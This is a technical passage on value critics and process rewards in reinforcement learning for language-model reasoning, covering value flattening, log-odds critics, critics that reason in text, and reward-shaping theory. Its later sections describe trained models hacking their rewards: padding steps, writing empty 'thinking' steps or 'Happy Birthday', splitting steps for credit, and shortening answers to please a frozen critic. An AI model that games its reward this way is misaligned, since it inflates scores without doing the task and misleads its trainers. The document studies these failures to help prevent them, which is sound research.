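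The table shows scores on AIME 2024 with the same 32-billion-parameter base model. DAPO is an improved variant of GRPO and also has no critic.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DeepSeek's GRPO run | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the looser limit | 46 |
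| VAPO without imitating correct answers | 54 |

*VAPO* reports scores of 60 to 61 in three repeated runs, with no training crashes. The two repairs from VC-PPO matter most, and if either is removed, training with a critic does worse than training without one. It is less certain that VAPO's lead over DAPO comes from the critic. DAPO already has the looser limit but doesn't imitate correct answers. Without that imitation, VAPO's lead shrinks from ten points to four, which is about one problem in 30.

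VAPO also depends heavily on its critic. Under the length rule, the actual reward has a weight of about e⁻²⁰, or two parts in a billion, at the first token of a long answer, so early tokens get almost all their credit from changes in the critic's predictions. Neither ByteDance paper tests whether those predictions can rank alternative next steps. PPO's critic nearly failed that test in VinePPO, and several critic designs from 2026 are meant to improve this ranking.

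## Why do learned critics miss changes within an answer?

The VinePPO paper found that an ordinary critic did little better than chance at picking the best of several next steps. Two studies from autumn 2026 tracked critics' predictions across whole answers and found a similar weakness.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with PPO. They took 64 answers and sampled 128 to 256 continuations at every 5% of each answer's length. The resulting Monte Carlo values often jumped from one point to the next, but the critic's predictions hardly moved, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction. They call this *value flattening*.

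As training went on, the critic's average score for an answer became better at predicting whether the answer was correct, but its scores varied less and less within each answer. A high overall AUC can hide this loss of variation.

Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. The grid is small enough to compare the critic's prediction for every square with the true value. With the same training settings, the predictions were smoother and less accurate on larger grids. Some of this is expected, since a fixed amount of training covers a large grid less thoroughly.

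In October, *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether the critic gets the direction of each change right. (The two studies share several authors.) The test used an 8-billion-parameter model, 64 problems with eight answers each, and 128 continuations from each of nine points in every answer. The PPO critic's predictions moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo values 50.34% of the time after 100 training steps and 45.91% after 500, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

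In one answer, the model correctly writes that sin²x = 0 when a = 0, then wrongly claims that the only solution is x = 0. Nearly every continuation sampled from before that claim succeeded, and almost none sampled from after it did. The Monte Carlo value therefore fell by 0.992 across the claim, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Noise in the Monte Carlo values explains some of the poor accuracy. When the true value stays at 0.5, two estimates from 128 continuations each typically differ by about 0.06, so the measured direction of a small change is often wrong. This noise pulls every critic's accuracy towards 50% but can't push it below, so an accuracy of 46% requires a systematic error, such as a drift in the critic's scores. True values rise and fall by equal amounts on average, but not equally often. If an answer gains a little at most steps and loses a lot at one, a critic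 whose scores drift slowly downwards through every answer will get most of the directions wrong.

A critic whose score barely changes within an answer spreads the blame for an error across the answer's tokens. Suppose the answer with the false claim fails, and the critic's score goes from 0.5 to 0.536 across the claim. With λ = 1, the first token of the claim gets an advantage of −0.5, and the tokens after the claim get about −0.54. Exact values would give about −1 and 0. By the no-bias proof, such errors only add noise when λ = 1, but they bias the updates when λ is below 1.

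### One outcome copied to every token

Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the critic's targets. PPO with λ = 1 gives every token of an answer the same target, the outcome R. Let v₁ to v_T be the critic's predictions along the answer and v̄ their average. Each error can be written as

vₜ − R = (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R).

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens gives

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

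The cross term disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the predictions, so the loss penalizes any change in them within an answer.

Even with this penalty, predicting the true values can give a lower loss than making flat predictions. In the earlier example, the question has a value of 0.5, and the first step leads with equal chance to a value of 0.8 or 0.2. If we score each answer only before and after that step, a critic that predicts the true values has a variance penalty of 0.0225, and its other term averages 0.1825, for a total loss of 0.205. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has no variance penalty, but its other term is 0.25, so its loss is higher.

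The training signal is weak, though, when the changes are small. In the example, tracking the change lowers the loss by 18%. If the step moved the value by only 0.05 in either direction, tracking the change would lower the loss by 0.5%, and the critic would have to learn to make that improvement from outcomes that are all 0 or 1.

Li and colleagues also suspect that critics miss these changes because training repeats nearly the same update at neighbouring tokens. Neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so the network's internal states for them are nearly the same. With a simple value head, the update from token t is proportional to (vₜ − R) × hₜ, where hₜ is the internal state, so neighbouring tokens push the head's weights in almost the same direction. A 5,000-token answer supplies 5,000 targets but only one outcome, and nearly all of the targets pull the scores towards that outcome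 together. The researchers measured the updates and found that those from two tokens became less alike as the distance between the tokens grew.

Their method, SP³O, applies the critic's loss only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, and also at 95% if the answer has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still scores every token, and the policy's training is otherwise the same. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model.

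| Where the critic has a target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every token (ordinary PPO) | 37.6% |
| Three random positions | 36.6% |
| 20%, 50% and 80% | 44.7% |
| 30%, 60% and 90% | 44.1% |
| 30%, 60% and 90%, plus 95% in long answers | 45.6% |

GRPO scored 39.3%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the improvement over PPO was much smaller, from 48.5% to 50.5%.

The row for random positions is the most informative. Random positions cut the number of targets just as sharply and limit the variance penalty to three predictions, yet they did slightly worse than ordinary PPO. So neither the penalty nor the number of targets can be the main cause. Repetition is a slightly more plausible explanation, because random positions sometimes fall close together. The late target may help for a separate reason, since adding it cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

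Sparse targets also brought the critic closer to the Monte Carlo values. Relative to each answer's average, its squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer. Those are the positions where it had targets, but a handful of example answers suggest that it also follows the values better in between.

### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues' critic outputs the change in value at each token and adds these changes up. An ordinary critic computes each prefix's value separately, so after a fatal mistake it has to produce a low score again at every later token.

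The right scale for adding comes from Bayes' rule. Let V be the value before a token and V′ the value after it. Then

V′ = V × P(token | prefix, success) / P(token | prefix),

1 − V′ = (1 − V) × P(token | prefix, failure) / P(token | prefix).

Dividing the first line by the second removes the shared denominator:

V′/(1 − V′) = V/(1 − V) × P(token | prefix, success) / P(token | prefix, failure).

The quantity V/(1 − V) is the odds of success. Each token multiplies these odds by a ratio, its frequency in successful answers divided by its frequency in failed ones. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the example, the good equation opens 80% of the successful answers and 20% of the failed ones. Its ratio is therefore 4, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The log-odds rise by log 4, or about 1.39. The rule holds for a fixed policy and a 0-or-1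 reward, as long as the value isn't already 0 or 1.

The TPPO critic accordingly predicts

V̂ₜ = σ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ),

where fᵢ is the network's output at token i. It learns from copied outcomes with a cross-entropy loss and needs no extra rollouts. Any sequence of values between 0 and 1 can be written as such a sum, so the new form makes some patterns easier to learn without adding any information. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing forces the learned outputs to equal the true log-ratios. Small errors can also pile up. An error of 0.001 at every token adds up to 5 over 5,000 tokens, enough to turn a prediction of 0.5 into 0.993.

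The researchers trained different critics on the answers of one fixed policy to isolate the effect of the new form. The TPPO critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same cross-entropy loss. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. When policy and critic trained together, the TPPO critic led by 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four of five checkpoints, partly because the PPO critic had deteriorated.

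The new critic's values probably still change far too little within an answer. Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0021 for the per-token changes in log-odds. Even 500 changes of that size in the same direction would move the log-odds by only 1.05, for example from a value of 0.5 to 0.74. For the value to drop by 0.992, the log-odds would have to fall by at least 11.

Yet average maths accuracy rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 35.4% and 38.5%. A two-point improvement in predicting the direction of changes seems too small to explain these gains, especially since the main runs used λ = 1, where the critic serves to reduce noise. The loss function explains some of the gains, since ordinary PPO also improved with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy, though less than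 TPPO did. TPPO's predictions were also closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position tested on AIME answers, and predictions that are more accurate in overall level reduce noise even if they get the direction of each change wrong.

The paper also reports that, at the last four checkpoints, the sign of TPPO's advantages matched a Monte Carlo reference 15.3 to 19.9 percentage points more often than PPO's did, but this is not strong evidence of better credit assignment. With λ = 1, the reference is R minus the Monte Carlo value. It is positive for every correct answer and negative for every wrong one, unless all 128 continuations end the same way as the original. In that case it is exactly zero, and the test counts practically any prediction as an error. Such prefixes seem to have been more common in the PPO model's answers. The Monte Carlo value changed between neighbouring positions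 13.8 to 19.8 percentage points less often in those answers than in the TPPO model's, and this difference makes up nearly all of the apparent gain.

### Too little computation in one pass

The network may also be unable to compute the value. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) argues that an ordinary critic has too few steps to do so, because it passes the text through a fixed number of layers however hard the problem is. Such networks fall within the complexity class TC⁰, which covers computations that finish in a fixed number of parallel stages. Earlier work constructed decision problems whose values are among the hardest to compute in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no network with a fixed number of layers can represent those values. A network that first writes out intermediate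 reasoning can, given enough tokens, because each token adds another pass through the layers. The proof concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show whether the values of half-finished maths answers are as hard to compute.

If this argument is right, bigger one-pass critics shouldn't help much. Shan and colleagues tested this by fixing the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and training critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its success. They used ten random seeds for each size. The critics' errors were similar at every size and differed widely between seeds.

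GenAC is an alternative critic that reasons in text. It reads the problem and the partial answer, writes around 300 tokens of analysis, and gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is then divided by ten. It is trained by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (R − v̂)², where v̂ is the prediction, so it still learns to minimise the squared error. GenAC critics had lower errors than one-pass critics at every size, and their errors fell as they grew. On problems like those in training, the squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for a one-pass critic. On AIME problems, it was 0.025, compared with 0.052.

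The researchers also sampled several next segments from the same prefix and measured how often each critic scored the best one highest. They estimated which segment was best using 32 rollouts per segment.

| Candidates | Guessing | One-pass critic | Critic that reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Credit within an answer depends on this ranking.

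Reasoning ability alone isn't enough to predict value accurately. GPT-5, given the same task without training, had a squared error of 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt also stated the policy's size and average success rate. Those hints closed only about a third of the gap to the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, which had an error of 0.058 without them and 0.051 with them. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than this critic, but it had not been trained on the policy.

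Better value estimates modestly improved the trained policy. The policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks. VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained one-pass critic, averaged 50.9% over three runs, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. The GenAC result comes from only one run, and each GenAC training step took about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step.

### Showing the critic what the policy can't see

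A critic needs less computation if it has the correct answer. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, August 2026) gave critics information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the model's other attempts at the same problem with their rewards. This keeps the average update correct if, given the prefix, the hidden information is independent of the next token. The correct answer meets this condition because it was fixed before the model began to write. A critic that saw the attempt's own reward, which fails the condition, would predict R exactly, so every advantage would be R − R = 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

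The researchers tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model on general reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn. The informed critic explained more of the variance in rewards than an ordinary critic on every task, and policies trained with it earned higher rewards. Both improvements were largest on Sudoku, where the critic was given the completed grid.

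The Sudoku result supports the view that critics lack computation. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so the completed grid contains nothing that a critic couldn't in principle work out from the puzzle. Providing the grid only removes the need to solve the puzzle in a single pass before judging the latest move. However, Venkatraman and colleagues measured explained variance over whole batches and didn't test whether the critic's predictions follow the changes within an attempt.

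For cases where the critic is poor, they propose a safer baseline called TETHER:

(1 − ρ) × (average reward of the other attempts) + ρ × (critic's prediction).

The weight ρ starts at 0. After each batch, the system works out which weight would have predicted the rewards best and moves ρ towards it for the next batch, because fitting ρ to the batch being scored would break the independence condition. TETHER earned higher rewards than an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but on Sudoku it earned lower rewards than using the group average alone.

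### Long answers and distant outcomes

A critic can also learn a shortcut from its data. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *S3AC* that, before reinforcement learning, only 5.0% of a 35-billion-parameter model's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic pretrained on the early answers can do well by lowering its score as the text gets longer, whatever the text contains, but this shortcut becomes badly wrong as the policy improves.

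The researchers therefore pretrained a critic on answers from policies of different strengths. Early in training, it predicted rewards better than a critic pretrained only on answers from the starting policy, though the gap narrowed as training continued. The final benchmark averages were 80.8% with the first critic and 79.9% with the second. The first critic was also trained on nearly ten times as many tokens, so the variety of the data may not fully explain the difference.

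They also found that the critic's new value head, with 2,048 weights, accounted for more than 99% of the squared size of the gradient during the first ten updates. Developers usually shrink any update that exceeds a set size. Here the head pushed updates over that limit, and shrinking them also reduced how much the network beneath learned. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of shrunken updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the critic's final loss was 0.20 either way.

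Shen and colleagues show two answers in which their critic's score does change. In one, the score rises when the text lists 4/5 as one of the possibilities and again when the text settles on 4/5, the correct answer. They picked these examples and did not run rollouts to check whether the true value rose at the same points.

Their 397-billion-parameter critic also had a lower training loss than their 35-billion-parameter one. The larger critic was trained on more data, and on different data, so its loss may be lower only because its outcomes were easier to predict. The result therefore doesn't clearly contradict Shan and colleagues' finding that size doesn't help.

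For agents that act over many turns, a critic's accuracy depends on the distance from the outcome. In *FROM OUTCOMES TO STEPS*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested PPO critics on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task and finished the task several times after each. The more steps remained, the less variance the critic explained and the less often it ordered two actions correctly. In the third of cases farthest from the end, its ordering was close to chance. Early actions may also differ less in their true effect. Noisy rollouts would then misorder them more often, which would lower any critic's measured accuracy.

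The VinePPO paper and Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend for maths answers, with critics' errors growing towards the end. The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Near the end of an answer, the true value has usually moved close to 0 or 1, so a critic that stays near 0.5 makes its largest errors there. Far from the end, the critic's errors may be small, but the differences it must detect to rank two actions are also small.

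Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, which predicts the probability of completing the task. It uses changes in that probability as extra credit, multiplied by a reliability weight. The weight is the product of two measures of how much the predictions improve on always guessing the average success rate. For predictions that are right on average, both measures equal the explained variance, so a critic that explains half the variance gets a weight of 0.25. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.75% with the full method, 48.00% without the reliability weight, 43.25% without the second output, and 36.25% with ordinary PPO.

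### Experiments that could separate the causes

Critics can miss these changes even when the policy is fixed. In Wang and colleagues' controlled test, ordinary critics learned from a fixed policy and still got the direction of change right only 51% of the time. A changing policy may still explain why accuracy fell below 50% during joint training.

The other explanations can all be true at once. A copied outcome carries little information about small changes, and a network that can't check a line of algebra in one pass couldn't make full use of a better target. Shan and colleagues' results suggest that computation matters even when the targets are poor. Their reasoning critic also learned from copied outcomes, at about 33 points in a 4,000-token answer, and it ranked continuations much better than a one-pass critic. In Li and colleagues' tests, one-pass critics trained with 16 or 64 targets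 per answer led to policies hardly better than those from ordinary PPO.

A direct test would be to train the same one-pass critic on Monte Carlo values from many rollouts, instead of on one outcome copied across the whole answer. These values vary within an answer, so the critic would have to track the changes to fit them. If it then got most large changes right on new problems, the copied targets would be the cause of the earlier failure. If its accuracy stayed near 50% despite plenty of such data, the more likely cause would be that a single pass provides too little computation.

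A complementary test of the same question would give a one-pass critic the correct answer and measure changes within attempts instead of explained variance. Both experiments should compare critics on the same answers and count large changes separately, because missing a fall of 0.99 is a serious error, while getting the sign of a 0.01 change wrong may only reflect noise.

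## What goes wrong when partial scores become the reward?

With λ = 1, even large errors in a critic's predictions leave the average update correct, because the predictions serve only as a baseline. A process reward instead trains the policy to increase the score of each step, so any error in the scores becomes part of the training objective.

A prefix's score affects only the credit given to the next token when it is used as a baseline, but when it is used as a reward it also affects the credit given to every earlier token, because those tokens produced the prefix. A policy trained on this reward therefore learns to reach high-scoring prefixes, whether or not they lead to good answers.

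Suppose a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1 and training uses the sum as the reward. A solution that reaches the right answer in three steps, scored 0.9 each, gets 2.7. A reply that restates the question in ten slightly different ways, scored 0.6 each, gets 6.0 without answering it. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for the right answer raises the correct solution's total to only 3.7.

Simple fixes cause other problems. Subtracting 0.7 from every step's score gives the padded reply a total of −1.0 and the good solution 0.6. But an honest six-step attempt at a hard problem, scoring 0.65 a step, then totals −0.3, which is less than the 0 for writing nothing. Averaging the scores instead lets easy steps hide a bad one. Steps scored 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 average 0.7, and adding ten trivial steps scored 0.95 raises the average to 0.89.

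*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported this failure with a real PRM, which a language model could exploit by repeating unnecessary steps. One of its remedies was to use the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward, which limits the total regardless of the number of steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which behaviour receives the most reward.

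### Paying only for changes

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of step reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. Take any fixed function Φ that gives each prefix a score, called its potential, and pay each token the change in potential:

F = Φ(next prefix) − Φ(prefix).

Let s₀ be the prompt, s_T the finished text, and s₁, s₂ and so on the prefixes between them. The payments add up to

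[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If every finished text has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt. Every policy's average reward on that prompt changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. In the padding example, if the prompt has potential 0.5, each reply's step rewards add up to −0.5, and only the outcome reward separates the two replies. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate.

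This result is closely related to the one about baselines. From any prefix s onwards, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s), so the next token's full credit is R − Φ(s), just as if Φ were a baseline. Similarly, Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for algorithms that learn a value for every action, rewarding changes in potential leads to the same updates as using the potential to set the starting values.

The guarantee depends on the potential being zero at the end. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that in tasks of limited length, any potential left over at the end biases the goal. Suppose developers use twice a scorer's output as the potential and forget to set it to zero at the end. A correct but untidy answer scored 0.2 gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, while a confident wrong answer scored 0.9 gets 0 + 1.8 = 1.8. Subtracting the prompt's potential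 lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the wrong answer still gets more. The potential also has to be set to zero when a text is cut off at a length limit.

If training rewards rises in the partial score, it must also penalise falls. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). A language model could similarly collect reward by repeatedly making mistakes and correcting them. If only gains count, it earns 0.4 each time its score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and returns to 0.8.

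If training discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per token, the added reward must be γΦ(next prefix) − Φ(prefix). According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential can change during training as long as the added rewards remain differences of this kind. Other parts of the training algorithm can break the guarantee. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model for how much a tool call improves a trial answer, but it trains with GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group, so it presents the theorem as support for its design and not as a guarantee. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews when such guarantees still hold under reward normalisation and bootstrapped critics.

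Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some task.

### Thinking steps without a solution

Summed PRM scores don't have this protected form. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The PRM scored well on ProcessBench, the usual test, with an F1 of 57.5. But when training summed the PRM's scores, the model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average on five maths benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

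One wrong solution shows how this happened. It began with three steps of "thinking" about how to approach the problem, followed by six solution steps that contained several errors. The PRM gave the thinking steps high scores, and summing gave them credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps got negative credit, including a correct one, because the errors after it had low scores. The update therefore made thinking steps more likely and solution steps less likely, and the model learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem.

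The PURE method replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Extra steps can't raise the minimum, so the padded reply in the earlier example gets 0.6 and the good solution gets 0.9. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight proportional to e^(−rᵢ/T), with T = 0.1 in training, so low scores count far more than high ones. For the wrong solution, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first incorrect step got the lowest.

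Taking the minimum score suits correctness scores better than values. If the value of an attempt falls to 0.2 after a mistake and recovers to 0.9 after a correction, the minimum is still 0.2, so the attempt counts as a bad one.

With the minimum, training on the PRM alone gave a benchmark average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. Combining the PRM with checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Most of the combination's lead over checked answers alone comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems on which its accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 60.0%. Without that benchmark, the averages are 46.0% for the combination and 45.3% for checked answers alone. The combination also led with two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

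Using the minimum delayed the exploitation of the PRM but did not end it. At around step 270 of the PRM-only run, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM that reads from left to right scores such a step without information about whether a solution follows, and a reply with very few steps has little chance of getting a low score. Cheng and colleagues found no remedy for this within the PRM and recommend including some checked answers.

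Training can also fail when the reward includes an answer check. In one run that combined this check with a process reward, doubling the weight of the process reward led the model to write long, repetitive replies that the answer checker accepted. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such replies.

### Splitting steps to collect more credit

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a process reward model only to find the first error. A correct answer earns 1 as usual. In a wrong answer, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The group average is then subtracted. The aim is to preserve good openings that ordinary GRPO would penalise. Of 3,000 wrong answers, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error.

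A longer opening earns credit for more tokens, though not more credit for each one. The policy marked its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to write more steps. Suppose a 300-token step contains an error in its last 30 tokens, so it earns nothing. If the policy splits the same reasoning into ten steps of 30 tokens, it earns credit for the first 270 tokens. On one algebra problem, the trained model took 26 steps, many of them a single line, such as "Solve for b".

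To fix this, the researchers stopped rewarding the last part of the correct opening, a stretch as long as the question. Steps added just before the error then earn nothing. On the same algebra problem, a model trained this way used four steps and reached the same answer. The fix doesn't completely remove the incentive to split steps. If the question in the 300-token example had 100 tokens, splitting the step would still earn credit for 170 tokens.

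A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 34.4% accuracy on eight maths benchmarks when the whole opening earned credit and 35.4% when only the shortened opening did. GRPO scored 33.7%, or 34.0% without its division by the standard deviation, which the new method also omits. The step inflation therefore increased verbosity more than it reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still depends on step markers that the policy controls.

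### Good turns and unfinished work

Scores can mislead a policy even when training doesn't add them up. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers, using tools to inspect footage and make cuts. One language model judged each turn, and another helped to judge the finished work. The credit for a turn was the usual GRPO advantage plus the turn's process score multiplied by a weight, λ. Training compared each process score with those at the same turn in other attempts, so an extra turn brought no automatic bonus.

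With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent inspected more images, reasoned at greater length, and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. A judge that scores one turn at a time can rate another check of the footage highly without accounting for the budget that check takes from the rest of the task. Including the outcome reward throughout training did not prevent this.

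The researchers then kept λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero by update 30, and trained on outcomes alone for the remaining 20. The table gives results on 81 tasks from films not in the training set.

| Training | Overall score | Selecting shots | Final sound and transitions | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
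| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process reward phased out | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

In shot selection, an agent that chose every candidate would score 0.478, about the same as the agent trained with a fixed process reward. Phasing out the process reward helped most with final sound and transitions, the longest task, where good and bad turns were the most mixed and a single reward for the whole attempt is least informative about each turn. It made little difference overall on the other three tasks.

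Early process rewards can thus teach useful habits, such as looking at the footage, before training shifts to the outcome reward. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase them out after seeing the outcome reward fall in the fixed run. The process reward was still rising at that point, so the problem could not be detected from it.

### A frozen critic as the only reward

Li and colleagues' critic could hardly rank attempts at the same problem after 256 tokens but did so fairly well after 4,096. They then took the policy from step 700 of ordinary PPO and the critic from step 800, froze the critic, and continued training the policy with the critic as the reward and no answer checker.

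The reward comes from the critic's score at the last token the model wrote, so an attempt that reaches the limit of 5,120 tokens gets a reward like any other. More than a quarter of attempts reached that limit. The critic's earlier predictions serve as the baseline.

In a run with an earlier policy and critic, using the raw score as the reward taught the policy to stop reasoning. Its answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score went from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it, while accuracy on test problems fell by 17 points. After 230 steps, accuracy had fallen by 32 points.

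The cause was a bias against longer attempts. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of attempts to 0.13 for those at the length limit. Most of this drop was accurate, since the share of correct answers fell from 0.92 to 0.14. But longer attempts also scored lower when the outcome was the same. Among correct attempts that ended before the limit, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increased. The critic had ranked attempts well despite this bias, but the bias let the policy raise its reward by writing less.

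The researchers removed the bias in four steps:

1. Grade 512 attempts with the answer checker and sort them into ten groups by length.
2. In each group, measure how far the average score of correct attempts is from the average for all correct attempts. Do the same for wrong attempts, and average the two differences.
3. Subtract this length offset from the score of every new attempt in that range of lengths.
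4. Give a reward of 1 if the result is above 0.5215, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if correct attempts of a certain length score 0.10 below the average for all correct attempts, and wrong ones score 0.05 below the average for all wrong attempts, the offset is the average of the two differences, −0.075. Subtracting it raises a score of 0.48 to 0.555, which passes. The cutoff is set so that 53.5% of attempts pass, the same share as are correct. The rule's results matched the checker's on 93.4% of the attempts used to set the cutoff.

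Neither the pass mark nor the length offset was enough alone. With a pass mark of 0.6 but no offset, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points. The next table shows results with the offset but no pass mark, where the reward was the corrected score itself. Correction strength measures the spread of the offsets relative to the gap in score between correct and wrong attempts. Accuracy is for the 30 problems of AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

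| Correction strength | Change in answer length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The reward still favored short answers when the correction was weak, but favored long ones when it was strong. The run with the strongest correction briefly beat PPO with an answer checker, which peaked at 25.0%, but then lost more than it had gained. Adding the pass mark kept length within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps, because a higher score earns no extra reward once an attempt has passed.

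After 300 steps, the model trained on the frozen critic averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for ordinary PPO with the answer checker and 40.0% for the starting policy. Li and colleagues describe this as parity. The comparison is a weak test, however, because 700 steps of PPO had already produced most of the improvement, and even training with the answer checker added only 1.8 points. The pass mark also became less reliable as the policy changed. By step 300, the share of attempts that passed exceeded the share that were correct by about 5 points, up from at most 1 point at the start. Using the answer checker for a random half of the attempts kept the gap to 1.3 points.

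Freezing the critic cut the time per training step by 28%, from 582 to 421 seconds, and saved 9.4 gigabytes of memory per processor. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. The earlier PPO run that produced the critic took 939 GPU-hours and relied on the answer checker throughout, though it also produced the starting policy that both methods used. If that run had served only to supply the critic, it would have taken about nine 300-step runs with the frozen critic to save as many GPU-hours as it used.

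Scoring unfinished attempts can save more compute, but it can also lower accuracy if the token limit is too short. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the attempts were unfinished, but scoring them gave an average accuracy of 47.6% during training, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit. PPO with the full 5,120 tokens reached 48.3% but took 388 GPU-hours, compared with 264 at the shorter limit. At 1,024 tokens, where fewer than 1% of attempts finished, training on the raw score lowered test accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%.

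Li and colleagues tested only one family of models, at 4 billion parameters, and trained it only on mathematics. The critic had learned from answers that a program could check, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on tasks without such a check.

### What makes a score exploitable

A partial score is exploitable if the policy can raise it by changing something that doesn't improve the outcome. In these experiments, that was the number of steps, the position of a step marker, the length of an answer or the look of a single turn. Such features can predict the outcome before training. Short answers were more often correct in Li and colleagues' data, but shortening an answer doesn't make it correct. Training can also exploit a score more than search does, because it makes the policy write more overrated texts, while search only picks them from what the policy already writes.

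Developers can look for these features in advance by comparing attempts at the same problem that had the same outcome. If the longer attempts score lower, as they did here, the policy will probably learn to write less. This method can find only the features that developers think to test. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit.

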